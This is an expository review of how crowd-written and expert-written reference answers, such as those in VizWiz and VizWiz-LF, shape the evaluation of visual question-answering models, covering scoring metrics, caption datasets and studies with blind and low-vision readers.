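# Expert-written and crowd-written reference answers for evaluating AI systems

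## Reference answers and the people who write them

A reference answer is an answer, usually written by a person, that researchers compare with a model's answer to score it. Researchers use reference answers to test systems that translate, summarize, caption pictures or answer questions, because having a program compare two texts costs far less than paying people to judge every output. Many reference answers are written by crowd workers, who earn a small sum per task through an online platform and usually have no training in the subject. For other tests, researchers pay experts to write them.

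Experts and crowd workers can write very different reference answers to the same question. A blind or low-vision person photographed a tube of lip balm and asked, "What is this?" Crowd workers answered with one word, "blistex". Years later, an expert describer, someone experienced in describing images or video for people who cannot see them, answered the same question: "The photo shows a tube of deep teal colored Blistex." In a second sentence, the describer mentioned the word "medicated" on the tube and a sun-protection label with an unclear number. Both answers are in VizWiz-LF, a dataset that Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) present in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*. They had describers answer 600 photo questions that crowd workers had already answered.

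### How a reference becomes a score

A test of this kind starts with a question and its reference answer. The model receives the question, here with the photo, and produces a candidate answer. A metric, meaning a fixed procedure for comparing texts, then scores how similar the candidate is to the reference. The model's overall score is the average across the whole test set. For the Blistex photo, Google's Gemini model produced the candidate "This is a tube of Blistex lip balm."

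Most such metrics use only the text, not the photo. If the reference omits a detail, a candidate that gets it right earns no credit for it, and if the reference is wrong, a correct candidate loses points.

Exact matching is the strictest metric. It gives Gemini's sentence a zero against "blistex" even though the sentence contains the word. Overlap metrics, which count shared words, are more lenient. One of Gemini's eight words appears in the crowd reference. Five appear in the describer's two sentences, but three of those five are "is", "a" and "of". BLEU, the usual overlap metric in translation, also counts shared sequences, typically up to four words long, so word order matters. ROUGE is its counterpart in summarization, and METEOR also accepts matching word stems and synonyms.

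Counting matching words works poorly when two people express the same thought differently. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although the second is a far better paraphrase. The paper's own metric, also called BERTScore, uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces for each word based on the words around it. Words with similar meanings in context get similar lists, so "imported" can count as a near match for "foreign". BERTScore pairs every word in the reference with its closest counterpart in the candidate, does the same in the other direction, and combines the average similarities.

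Similarity of meaning is still only a rough measure of correctness. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, give pairs such as "the man on the left" and "the man on the right", or "there is a dog" and "there is no dog". The answers in each pair are nearly alike, but at most one can be right.

Mañas and colleagues' metric, LAVE, instead uses a model judge, a language model that grades the candidate. The judge receives a description of the task, eight worked examples, the question, the reference answers and the candidate. It writes a short justification and then a rating: 1 for incorrect, 2 for ambiguous or incomplete, 3 for correct. LAVE rescales these ratings to 0, 0.5 and 1. Mañas and colleagues also tried giving the judge information about the image but found no significant benefit, so the standard version omits it. Such a judge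 can recognize a paraphrase and detect a "no", but its information about the particular photo still comes from the reference.

### Why metrics need checking too

To test whether one of these metrics is useful, researchers ask people to rate a batch of candidate answers, score the same answers with the metric, and calculate how closely the two sets of scores are related. The result is the metric's accuracy, usually a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

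A metric can pass this check on one task and fail it on another. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the outputs of 363 translation and captioning systems and found that it followed human judgments better than existing metrics did. Mañas and colleagues ran the check on visual question answering (answering a question about an image), with about 22,000 answers and five human raters for each. Embedding metrics followed the ratings less closely than exact matching did, and LAVE followed them most closely. The embedding metrics probably did worse because the answers were short. When an answer is one or two words long, a single near-synonym or near-miss decides whether it is right.

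Exact matching also had many faults. Mañas and colleagues examined 400 answers that matched at most one of ten references, although at least four of five raters had accepted them. In about a third of cases, the question had several good answers. For example, asked what some sticks in a picture are for, one person says "balance" and another "pushing". In 28%, the candidate answer gave more or less detail than the references or was wordier, and in 21% it was a near-synonym.

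The researchers also concluded that the human raters had been wrong in 8% of those 400 cases. Agreement among raters across the study was only moderate, at 62 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Mañas and colleagues attribute much of this to ambiguous questions and answers. Disagreement among raters limits how closely a metric can be expected to match their ratings.

### From a phone service to a dataset

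The questions in VizWiz-LF come from a service that blind people used in daily life. In *VizWiz*, Bigham, Jayant and colleagues (2010) built an iPhone application that let a blind person take a picture, speak a question and hear answers from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They designed it above all for speed. When a user began taking a picture, the application alerted a server, which started recruiting workers and kept them busy with old questions until the new one arrived. Most jobs paid one or two cents for three answers, and none paid more than three cents.

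Eleven blind people tried the service for a week and asked 82 questions. Twenty-two were about color, 14 were open requests such as "what is this?", and 12 asked for text to be read. A third of the questions couldn't be answered from the photo, most often because it was too dark or blurry. The first reply took a little over two minutes on average and was correct in 71 of the 82 cases, counting accurate explanations of why a photo was unusable. By the third reply, every user had received a correct one. Each question cost about seven cents for an average of 3.3 answers, so Bigham and colleagues had a good argument for buying several quick answers in case some were wrong.

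Workers in the trial spent an average of 36 seconds on a question. Huh and colleagues later quote this figure when they contrast the crowd with their describers, but it comes from the live service in 2010. The crowd answers in their comparison come from a separate task that other researchers set up years later.

Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) ran that task in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, using questions from the public version of the application, which had gathered 72,205 questions from 11,045 users over four years. They kept only questions whose askers had agreed to share them and removed photos that might identify someone or offend, which left 31,173 questions. They discarded the replies users had originally received, which came from a mixture of crowd workers, image-recognition software, social media contacts and email, and collected new answers for training and testing algorithms.

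For each question, ten Mechanical Turk workers in the United States saw the photo and typed an answer. Their instructions were to write "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence", or to enter "Unsuitable Image" if the photo was too poor to use and "Unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. For 28.6% of the questions, at least half the workers chose one of those two labels. The median answer was one word long.

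Workers on the live service often told users how to take a better picture, and users wanted more of that exchange. When workers for the dataset found a photo too blurry, they entered a fixed label instead of giving advice.

Gurari and colleagues scored models against all ten answers. Huh and colleagues wanted one short reference per question, so they used the majority answer, which in one case was "blistex". Majority voting removes stray errors, but it can also discard good answers. When someone asked which spices were in a cabinet, workers who listed celery salt, oregano and Mrs. Dash seasoning were outvoted by those who typed "unanswerable".

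### Why the answers were so short

Gurari and colleagues adapted VizWiz's instruction to avoid complete sentences, and its ten answers per question, from *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the best-known dataset of questions about images. Under *VQA*'s scoring rule, a candidate answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten people gave exactly that answer, two thirds if two did and one third if one did. Before comparing answers, the scoring program converts them to lowercase, removes punctuation and articles, and turns number words into digits.

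This rule only works if people often type the same thing. They do when the answer is one word, as 89% of the answers about real photos in VQA were, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that this brevity made automatic evaluation feasible. Ten people writing two sentences each about a tube of lip balm would almost never produce the same text twice. BLEU and ROUGE were not workable alternatives at the time. One-word answers contain no sequences to compare, and Agrawal and colleagues noted that both metrics tracked human judgment poorly on longer image captions. They also rejected an early embedding method because it grouped "left" with "right", the same weakness that Mañas and colleagues described eight years later.

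Models at the time could not have used longer references anyway. The best system in the 2015 paper picked from a list of the 1,000 most common answers instead of writing text. That list covered about 83% of all the answers people had given. Three years later, Gurari and colleagues tested systems that had been trained on a successor to VQA and chose from 3,000 answers. Only 824 of the 3,000 most common VizWiz answers were on that list, and accuracy without retraining was about 14%.

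So the models, the metric and the instructions to workers suited one another, but the arrangement caused problems even for short answers. Luo and colleagues (2021), in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, argue that the difficulty of scoring open-ended answers forced dataset builders to restrict them to a word or a short phrase. In another dataset, they found that the only accepted answer to "Who is holding the bat?" was "batter", so "batsman" and "hitter" scored zero. People's answers run into the same problem. When Gurari and colleagues scored each worker's answer in VizWiz against the other nine, human accuracy was 75%.

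Short reference answers were no longer enough once models began to write whole sentences. In an example from Huh and colleagues' conference slides, the reference answer "soy milk" cannot be used to check what a model writes about the brand, flavor or nutritional information.

The workers who typed one word in the Blistex example were doing what the task asked, so their answers are poor evidence of what they would have written with several minutes and a request for detail. The crowd and expert references in VizWiz-LF differ in who wrote them, how much time the writers had, and what instructions they received. A comparison between the references cannot by itself separate the effects of these three differences.

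### What makes a describer an expert

Huh and colleagues hired 20 describers through the freelance platform Upwork, all with experience describing images for blind and low-vision people. Such experience is a looser standard than a medical license or a law degree, but the profession does have written guidance. The Described and Captioned Media Program's *Description Key* advises describers to work out what the audience most needs to know, start with the general picture and then add details, using clear, concise language suited to the audience's age. The American Printing House for the Blind's *Audible Image Description Checklist* adds that describers should report what is visible without interpreting it, and include color only when it is significant.

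The Blistex answer follows most of this guidance. It gives the object first, then the print on it, and marks one number as unclear. Including "deep teal" is debatable, because the DCMP guidance is for video programs, where the describer must guess what viewers need and fit it into the time available. Someone who asks a question about a photo has already said what they need, so a describer who keeps habits from video description may include more than the person wanted.

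Formal certification for audio describers has been slow to arrive. The Academy for Certification of Vision Rehabilitation and Education Professionals (ACVREP) drafted criteria for a "Certified Audio Description Specialist", covering a body of knowledge, applied skills and a code of ethics. The public commented on the draft in 2024, and the committee was still at work in June 2025, according to *An Update on Audio Description Specialist Certification* (2025) from the American Council of the Blind (ACB). A separate ACB notice invites working describers, editors and quality-control specialists to take a survey that will shape the exam, but excludes people who only consume audio description. The exam will therefore rest largely on what professionals think a describer should know, and BLV readers may have other views.

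An "expert describer" is therefore best understood as someone who has described photos before, knows the conventions of the work and has some idea of how the audience will use the answer. The term does not imply special knowledge of what is in the photo. For example, a describer can set out the text on a medicine bottle in a sensible order without knowing anything about the drug.

Writing references is also a different job from rating answers, and different people can do each. Researchers can reuse a written reference for every model they test later, but they need new ratings for each new model. In VizWiz-LF, describers wrote answers, and 20 BLV and 20 sighted people ranked and rated those answers and the answers of two models. Only sighted raters who had the photo scored correctness. The others scored plausibility, meaning how likely the answer seemed to be correct. A blind rater cannot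 check "deep teal" against the tube, but is better placed than most describers to judge whether the phrase was helpful.

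## How expert answers are collected, and how they differ from crowd answers

To build VizWiz-LF, Huh and colleagues drew 2,500 photo questions at random from VizWiz. They discarded incomplete questions, such as "Is this?", and questions about the service itself, such as whether someone was answering 24 hours a day. That left 2,447, which they sorted into four types. Identification questions ask what an object is. Description questions ask about something visible, such as a color, a count or a style. Reading questions ask someone to read text. "Others" covers questions that combine several requests or need reasoning or outside knowledge.

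The set has 600 questions, 150 chosen at random from each of four types. Equal numbers make the types easy to compare, but an average over all 600 doesn't reflect how often blind people ask each type. "What is this?" was the most common question in VizWiz, so the set probably has too few identification questions to be representative.

Huh and colleagues kept blurry and dark photos, and questions the crowd had labeled unanswerable, to see how describers and models would handle them. The crowd labeled 230 of the 600 questions (38%) unanswerable by majority vote.

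The researchers encouraged the 20 describers to write ideal, detailed answers, and the describers spent about four minutes on each. At least one apparently used some of that time for research. In Huh and colleagues' appendix, a describer who was asked how much a package of tissues weighed replied that no weight was visible "or discoverable by Google search".

A single describer answered each question, and each describer wrote about 30 answers on average. Huh and colleagues preferred one answer to each of many questions over several answers to fewer questions. As a result, the dataset doesn't show how much two describers would differ on the same photo. VizWiz has ten crowd answers per question, so readers can see how much crowd workers differ.

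### Twenty-four times as many words

The describers' answers averaged 41.2 words, about 24 times the 1.7-word average of the crowd's majority answers to the same questions. Huh and colleagues also collected answers from six models: OpenAI's GPT-4V, Gemini, and the open models LLaVA, Qwen-VL-Chat, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2. Much newer models have since replaced them, so the figures for these six are mainly useful as a comparison from the same period.

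Average words per answer:

| Question type | Crowd | Describers | GPT-4V | LLaVA | Qwen | InstructBLIP | Gemini | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1.8 | 42.9 | 72.0 | 28.9 | 21.2 | 14.9 | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Description | 1.6 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 15.0 | 13.5 | 17.4 | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| Reading | 1.8 | 39.8 | 66.5 | 22.2 | 18.6 | 20.2 | 16.3 | 12.1 |
| Others | 1.6 | 47.9 | 96.6 | 41.9 | 34.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 12.6 |
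| All | 1.7 | 41.2 | 73.2 | 27.0 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 16.4 | 12.3 |

The describers wrote least for description questions, where a color or a number may be enough, and most for the mixed group. The crowd's answers barely varied in length. GPT-4V wrote nearly 1.8 times as much as the describers, while the other five models wrote two thirds as much or less.

The describers' answers also varied widely in length, with a standard deviation of 34 words, almost as large as the average. One describer, asked about the color of some fabric, wrote only "This fabric in this image is a light, minty green." Another, asked for the expiration date on a package of non-dairy cheese, wrote only that it was not visible in the image.

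### What the extra sentences do

Many of the additional words do something other than answer the question. Three of the researchers read 100 sample answers, labeled the purpose of each sentence, and merged overlapping labels until they had eight functional roles. A sentence can have up to three roles. The table shows the share of describers' answers that contained each role at least once, with examples adapted from the researchers' labeling guide.

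| Role | Example | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of the photo | The photo seems to show a carton of chocolate soymilk. | 50% | 50% |
| Answer | It expires in September 2015. | 96% | 62% |
| Answer failure | I can't see an expiration date. | 6% | 56% |
| Auxiliary information | The carton holds 8 fluid ounces. | 53% | 45% |
| Auxiliary failure | The nutrition facts are too blurry to read. | 2% | 3% |
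| Explanation | There are soybeans in the picture, so it is probably soymilk. | 35% | 58% |
| Suggestion | A clearer photo would help. | 6% | 27% |
| Miscellaneous | Let me know if you need anything else. | 3% | 7% |

Asked "What is this?" about a photo of a keyboard, the crowd answered "keyboard". The describer called it "a blurry close up of a keyboard" and mentioned some reflected light. In one sentence, the describer confirmed what the photo shows, answered the question and commented on the image quality.

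A second set of labels records where the information in a sentence comes from. Image content is what the photo shows, such as a pink bottle. Image quality covers remarks about blur, lighting or framing. External information is general knowledge, for example that expiration dates are usually near the top or side of a bottle. On answerable questions, 97% of the describers' answers included image content, 24% image quality and 12% external information. On unanswerable ones, the figures were 77%, 50% and 25%.

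When a photo was poor, describers more often explained the problem and suggested what to do about it. They also hedged their answers. Of their responses to "unanswerable" questions, 62% contained an answer and 56% contained an admission of failure, so at least 18% contained both. In a typical case, a describer guesses from the color that a jar holds pasta sauce, but warns that the label is not fully legible. Crowd workers could not express such a guess because they had to choose between a short phrase and a fixed label. The 62% also partly reflects disagreement between describers and crowd workers over which questions could be answered.

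For answerable questions, the most common addition was auxiliary information. Someone who asks about the color of a T-shirt might also learn about its logo or the color of the pants. Of the 2,454 role labels on describers' sentences, 34% were "answer", 25% "auxiliary information" and 15% "explanation". The share of "answer" labels was 60% for Gemini, because it often wrote a single sentence, and 23% for GPT-4V.

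GPT-4V used several of the supporting roles more than the describers did. On unanswerable questions, 84% of its answers contained an explanation and 63% contained a suggestion. About half of all its answers drew on external information. A wide range of roles is therefore poor evidence that an experienced person wrote an answer.

The researchers applied the "answer" label to incorrect answers too, so the label doesn't mean that an answer is right. Gemini's responses to unanswerable questions contained an answer 87% of the time and an admission of failure 14% of the time. Gemini gave a date for the cheese whose date the describer could not see.

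### How reliable the role labels are

Five of the researchers labeled 180 answers (522 sentences), with three people labeling each answer. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.76 for functional roles. For information sources, Huh and colleagues report 0.87 in the main text and 0.81 in the appendix, both high.

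GPT-4 labeled the remaining answers, using the definitions and eight worked examples. The researchers checked its labels with an F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. GPT-4 scored 0.74 for roles, compared with 0.79 between pairs of humans. Labeling every sentence "answer" would have scored 0.35.

The gap between GPT-4 and people may be larger than the difference between those two numbers. The researchers compared GPT-4 with the majority label of three people, but they got the 0.79 by comparing individuals with one another. Humans scored 0.89 against the majority label, which is too high because each person's own vote helped decide the majority. A fair human score probably lies between 0.79 and 0.89.

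The reliability of the labels also depends on the role. GPT-4 scored 0.86 on suggestions, 0.84 on answers and 0.79 on answer failures, but only 0.40 on confirmations and 0.18 on auxiliary failures. People also struggled with confirmations (0.51), partly because a sentence that confirms the photo can also answer "What is this?" The finding that half of the describers' answers confirmed the photo is therefore only approximate. The rise in admissions of failure from 6% to 56% is much too large to be explained by labeling errors.

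### What the comparison leaves open

Huh and colleagues take the 24-fold difference in length as a sign that the older short answers were insufficient. But the crowd workers had been told to be brief, and Gurari and colleagues found that only about one answer in 10,000 in the full VizWiz dataset had more than four words.

The describers' experience may not explain why their answers differ from the crowd's, because the two groups also had different amounts of time, different instructions and different purposes. The crowd wrote labels for algorithms, while the describers wrote full replies. Both groups knew who had asked the questions. Gurari and colleagues told their crowd workers that blind people had taken the photos and asked the questions.

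A little arithmetic makes the problem clearer. Suppose crowd workers had received the describers' instructions, time and purpose, and had written *C* words on average. The difference in length then splits into two parts:

41.2 − 1.7 = (41.2 − *C*) + (*C* − 1.7)

The first part is the effect of using describers instead of crowd workers when both have time and are asked for detail. The second is the effect of giving crowd workers those conditions. If *C* were 30, the choice of writer would account for 11.2 of the 39.5 extra words, and the conditions would account for the other 28.3. *C* is unknown because VizWiz-LF has no crowd answers written under those conditions, but other projects show what crowd workers write when the rules are looser.

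### Crowd workers with more room to write

Naik, Potts and Kreiss recruited 100 people for *Context-VQA* on Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform. Each person saw six images, each with a question and a type of website where the image might appear, such as a shop or a news site. They explained why the image might be there and then answered the question. The task description doesn't mention limiting answers to a short phrase, and answers averaged 11 words. The researchers think expressions of uncertainty and additional details account for most of that length. Describers in VizWiz-LF also added both.

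The figure of 11 words may not be typical of crowd answers, for two reasons. First, half the participants who wrote questions had seen only a description of the image, and people who can't see an image tend to ask more open-ended questions, which need longer answers. Second, Naik and colleagues removed participants who wrote very short justifications or thought they had done the task wrong. This left 568 of the 1,260 answers, probably from the more careful participants.

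*Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) allows a comparison with more closely matched photos and workers. The researchers collected five captions for each of 39,181 photos from the VizWiz application, using Mechanical Turk, which had also supplied the one-word answers. They asked workers to write at least eight words and to describe everything that might be important to a blind person. The captions averaged 13 words, almost eight times the length of the VizWiz answers.

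Workers were also instructed not to describe problems with image quality, and to summarize important text rather than copy out every phrase. If a photo was too poor to caption, they could press a button that inserted a standard sentence saying so. Describers mentioned image quality in half of their answers to unanswerable questions, which caption writers were not allowed to do. Crowd workers can explain and suggest things when a task lets them, as they did when they gave photo advice on the original phone service.

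The captions, though longer, did not always include what the photographer wanted to know. The researchers looked for the crowd's most common short answer in each photo's five captions and found it for about a third of the answerable questions. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so the true share is probably higher. Still, people who write general captions have to guess what matters because they have no specific question to answer.

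Crowd workers can write far more than 13 words. For *A Hierarchical Approach for Generating Descriptive Image Paragraphs* (Krause, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), Mechanical Turk workers wrote one paragraph on each of 19,551 images. The paragraphs averaged 67.5 words, about six times the 11.3-word average for captions in COCO, a standard dataset that supplied many of the images. The sentences were about as long as COCO captions, so the extra length came from writing more of them. The workers were experienced, with at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more, but the researchers did not require a background in description.

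Krause and colleagues also found that one paragraph could contain more detail than five captions of the same image combined. Each caption writer had described the whole scene in a sentence, so the captions largely repeated one another. Ten short answers to a VizWiz question are likely to be repetitive too. For example, if ten people each answer with a product's brand, their answers will leave out its sun-protection label.

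These results give a wide range for *C*. At Context-VQA's 11 words, describers would write about 30 more words than crowd workers in similar conditions, but at the paragraphs' 67.5 words, they would write 26 fewer. Neither number is a good estimate, because describing a whole image is a different task from answering a question. But they do show that length alone is a poor indicator of a writer's expertise.

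### Long captions from trained writers

Researchers who build image generators and captioning models often want descriptions of 100 words or more, and some specify the length. For *Paragraph-to-Image Generation with Information-Enriched Diffusion Model* (2023), 20 hired annotators had to write between 50 and 500 words about each of 3,000 images.

The longest descriptions come from a crowdsourcing platform. *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (Urbanek, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Densely Captioned Images dataset. For each image, a worker wrote a short caption, then described each region that software had marked out, and finally wrote an overall description explaining how the regions fitted together. All this text averages 1,111 words per image. The overall descriptions alone average about 145 words, according to *DOCCI* (Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024).

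Urbanek and colleagues screened their crowd workers in stages. They first asked candidates to describe a picture and list what they would include if they had to write 1,000 meaningful words about it. They received over 800 submissions, let about 250 workers through to trial tasks, and gave 120 of them access to the full job. About 80 contributed regularly. The researchers audited the work, gave feedback, and paid bonuses to people who were slow but exceptionally good. Although these workers started as crowd workers, they had considerable experience in describing images after many such tasks.

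Onoe and colleagues also trained and tested their writers. Candidates for the final stage studied the guidelines, attended training sessions and described ten images. They needed a score of at least four out of five and could retake the test up to three times. The work had three stages: notes on the main objects and their features, a first draft, and a fuller revision. The finished descriptions averaged 136 words.

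Quality control also favored longer descriptions. The team checked the shortest tenth for missing details and had annotators rewrite the ones that failed. The resulting descriptions were detailed enough that people could use one to find its photo among five similar ones 97% of the time. *CapArena* (2025), a later benchmark for detailed captions, uses DOCCI's images and human-written descriptions.

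For *ImageInWords*, Garg, Burns and colleagues (2024) hired more than 20 annotators whose backgrounds were closer to the usual idea of an expert, with experience in fields such as creative writing, art, history and photography. After a month of training, the annotators corrected and expanded image descriptions drafted by a model, then took turns improving one another's versions. The descriptions averaged 217 tokens (close to words here), compared with 136 in DOCCI by the same count.

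| Dataset | Writers | Task | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | Crowd workers | Answer in a brief phrase | 1.7 |
| Context-VQA | Crowd workers | Answer a question | 11.0 |
| VizWiz-Captions | Crowd workers | Describe in at least eight words | 13.0 |
| VizWiz-LF | Experienced describers | Answer ideally and in detail | 41.2 |
| Stanford image paragraphs | Crowd workers with strong records | Write a paragraph | 67.5 |
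| DOCCI | Trained and tested annotators | Describe all key features, in three stages | 135.9 |
| ImageInWords | Trained annotators with relevant backgrounds | Expand drafts in several rounds | 217.2 (tokens) |
| Densely Captioned Images | Screened and coached crowd workers | Describe every useful region and the whole | 1,111 |

Answer length varies much more with the task than with the writer's background. The terms "expert" and "crowd" are also unreliable. Garg and colleagues call their own annotators "crowd workers" in the body of their paper, and use the same term for DOCCI's trained writers.

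Garg and colleagues had annotators write new descriptions for 100 DOCCI photos, and raters compared them side by side with the originals. The raters found the new description more specific in 87% of cases and the original more specific in 5%. They preferred the new description 52% to 10% for covering everything important and 47% to 12% for avoiding invented details. These differences are large and concern more than length. But the new descriptions also benefited from model drafts, separate notes on each object and several rounds of editing, so the annotators' backgrounds may explain only part of the improvement.

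There is better evidence that practice and knowledge of the subject help. Early in the ImageInWords project, annotators used filler phrases and adjectives that the image did not support, but direct feedback improved their writing considerably. Agreement between the first and second versions of a description also roughly doubled over time, which Garg and colleagues attribute to annotators learning from one another's edits. They also found that pictures of art required specialized vocabulary. For DOCCI, Onoe and colleagues preferred American writers because most of the photos came from the United States. The photographer also added notes on difficult subjects such as dinosaur tracks. Without those notes, a professional describer might have done no better than anyone else.

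What counts as skilled writing also depends on the reader. Garg and colleagues told annotators to avoid openings like "In this image", which add no visual detail. The describer in the Blistex example began with "The photo shows". Such an opening wastes space in a caption for training a model, but it can reassure a blind person who doesn't know whether the camera was pointing at the right thing.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

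Researchers could separate these influences with a crossed experiment that tests all eight combinations of writer (experienced describer or crowd worker), time limit (40 seconds or four minutes), and instructions (to write a brief phrase or a detailed answer). Everyone would answer the same photo questions, for the same stated purpose and at the same hourly rate.

The researchers could assign time limits and instructions at random, but not years of experience. Describers may also differ from crowd workers in education or motivation, and a simple comparison would not separate those differences from skill. One remedy is to give a random selection of the crowd workers some training in description. If their answers improved, the training would be the likely cause.

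Each question would need several writers in every combination, and no writer should see the same photo twice. Otherwise, one writer's unusually long descriptions could look like an effect of profession.

The most direct test of experience would compare describers and crowd workers who were all given four minutes and asked for detail. Comparing the two groups under the brief-phrase rule would show whether experience makes short answers more accurate. The effects of time and instructions would depend on each other. Extra time can't make an answer much longer if the writer has to stop after a few words, and a request for detail is hard to meet in 40 seconds. Someone who types 40 words a minute would write about 27 words in that time if they spent none of it studying the photo.

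Word counts and functional roles would be easy to measure, but they would miss much of what a good describer may contribute. Given the same time and instructions as a crowd worker, a describer might write less and still choose the details better. Sighted judges who don't know who wrote each answer should check every statement against the photo and note any important omissions.

Even a much smaller study would help. VizWiz-LF contains the describers' detailed answers to 600 questions, so researchers could give crowd workers the same questions and the same request, with four minutes per question. Collecting one answer to each question would take about 40 hours of work and provide an estimate of *C*. The main difficulty would be making sure that people wrote the answers. Urbanek and colleagues already had to filter out bots during screening, and a worker today could easily paste in a model's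 description.

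## Whether readers find expert answers more useful

Huh and colleagues ran two studies with BLV readers to test whether the extra detail in describers' answers helps the people who ask the questions. In the first, a preliminary survey, eight BLV people ranked the crowd's short answer and the describer's long answer to each question. They also rated each answer from 1 to 3, with 3 the best.

| Measure | Crowd's short answers | Describers' long answers |
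|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons ranked first | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Clarity | 1.92 | 2.70 |
| Helpfulness | 1.93 | 2.65 |
| Relevance | 2.18 | 2.60 |
| Plausibility | 2.38 | 2.68 |

The main text of the paper says that participants preferred long answers "75% more often" than short ones, which would mean that long answers won about 64% of the comparisons. The table in the appendix gives their win rate as 75%, three times that of the short answers. The table is probably right, because its standard deviation of 0.43 matches a 75% win rate, so the main text probably understates the result by mistake.

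Huh and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for this preference, but they don't say how many comparisons the eight people made. With a 75% win rate, a simple test would reach that value after roughly 60 independent choices. Several choices by one person aren't independent, and eight people is a small sample, so the true size of the preference is uncertain.

Like the dataset, the survey can't separate the effect of who wrote an answer from the effect of its length, because no one was asked to choose between a describer's answer and an equally long one from a crowd worker. Some of the gap probably comes from the format alone. The describers' largest advantage was in clarity, and a one-word answer such as "blistex" wasn't meant to be a clear piece of writing. If the survey included questions that the crowd had labeled unanswerable, readers would have preferred almost any explanation of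 the problem to the label.

Participants ranked the short answer higher when a question asked about one attribute of an object, such as "What is the color of this t-shirt?" Such questions are common. Users often asked about color in the trial of the original phone service.

### Three kinds of long answer

The second study, with 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people, left out the crowd's answers and compared the describers' answers with those from GPT-4V and Gemini. In a 90-minute video call, each person ranked the three answers to each of 12 questions. They then rated 36 answers for relevance, helpfulness, fluency and plausibility (or correctness, if they were sighted and had the photo). Each of the 36 answered a different question, because two answers that agreed on the same question might have made each other seem more believable.

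Huh and colleagues also varied what people knew about the photo. Sighted participants rated answers with or without seeing it. BLV participants rated them with or without a short description that crowd workers had written.

Of the 20 BLV participants, 16 had been blind or low-vision from birth and 16 were totally blind, so the study included few people who use their remaining sight to check an answer. The participants also all judged answers to somebody else's question. The person who took the Blistex photo was probably holding the tube and may have only wanted to know which tube it was.

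Every group ranked the describers and GPT-4V above Gemini, often because their answers contained more information. Because GPT-4V shared this advantage, the ranking supports detailed answers more than it supports describers.

BLV participants preferred Gemini's shorter answers for their relevance. They said GPT-4V often added information they didn't need, such as a shirt's surroundings when the question was about its color. They also found its remarks about blurry photos repetitive. They knew their photos were often poor, and wanted to hear about the quality only when it explained why the model couldn't answer.

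In the first survey, by contrast, the long answers scored higher on relevance. Both results could hold if relevance rises with length at first and then falls. A one-word crowd answer may leave out something the reader needs, and a paragraph from GPT-4V is likely to include several things the reader doesn't need. Gemini's answers, typically a single sentence, fall in between. This explanation is only plausible, because the two studies used different people and different comparisons.

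BLV participants rated extra details as less relevant than sighted participants did. One likely reason is that a sighted person can skim a paragraph for the color of a shirt, while someone using a screen reader has to listen until the color is mentioned. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a typical describer's answer takes 16 seconds to hear and a typical GPT-4V answer takes 29. Many screen-reader users listen much faster, but the ratio is the same.

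### When a wrong answer sounds right

BLV participants gave all three sources high scores for plausibility, averaging 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sighted participants who could see the photos rated Gemini's answers well below those from the other two sources for correctness and helpfulness, because they noticed wrong information. A BLV reader's helpfulness rating therefore measures how much an answer would help if it were true.

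For one question in the dataset, a reader cannot tell from the wording which of three answers, if any, identifies a car correctly. The user asked for the car's make, model and license plate number. GPT-4V called it a Chevrolet Corvette and declined to read the plate. Gemini called it a Chevrolet Cavalier and gave a full plate number. The describer called it a white mid-size Chrysler and said the plate was blurry but seemed to have four numbers.

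An expert's answer is no easier to check than the crowd's. When someone asked about the color of a piece of bedding, the crowd answered "yellow", Gemini "pale yellow" and GPT-4V "light yellow or cream". The expert describer called it "soft orange" and mentioned pink, yellow and red flowers. The describer gave more detail than the crowd, but that doesn't make "orange" more likely to be right.

In interviews, BLV participants said that extensive detail made the describers' and GPT-4V's answers seem more correct, while expressions of uncertainty made answers seem less correct. Gemini expressed uncertainty less often, and participants trusted its answers even though they were brief. It makes sense to trust an answer less when its writer admits doubt, but this means that a describer who truthfully reports an unreadable label can score lower on plausibility than a model that invents a date.

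The same gap between trust and accuracy appears when people use a model for their own purposes. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind or low-vision people an application built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The application described each photo in one sentence and then answered questions about it. Participants made 551 diary entries and, in most of them, rated their satisfaction and trust. The researchers checked the model's output against the photos.

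The opening descriptions were very accurate, with no invented details in 92% of cases, but the answers to later questions were much worse. Of 549 questions that the photos could answer, the model got 57% fully right, gave at least some false information on 22%, and declined to answer 11%. On questions about text and graphics, 35% of responses contained false information, including wrong cooking times and a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Participants still rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 on average and their trust at 3.76.

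Those averages cover the accurate opening descriptions as well as the answers, so some of the satisfaction was deserved. GPT-4o is also an old model, and its error rate shouldn't be taken as typical of current ones, but how users caught its errors is still relevant. Users usually gave low ratings when they had another source of information. One person went to the wrong airplane seat. Another asked whether some cheese had blue mold and was told no, but a friend later said it did.

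In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) observed the same thing among 11 blind users of Be My AI, a widely used photo-description service. One participant rejected its reading of February 2024 as the expiration date on a bag of salad because she knew the salad couldn't be that old. A few others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine dials, which were hard to check.

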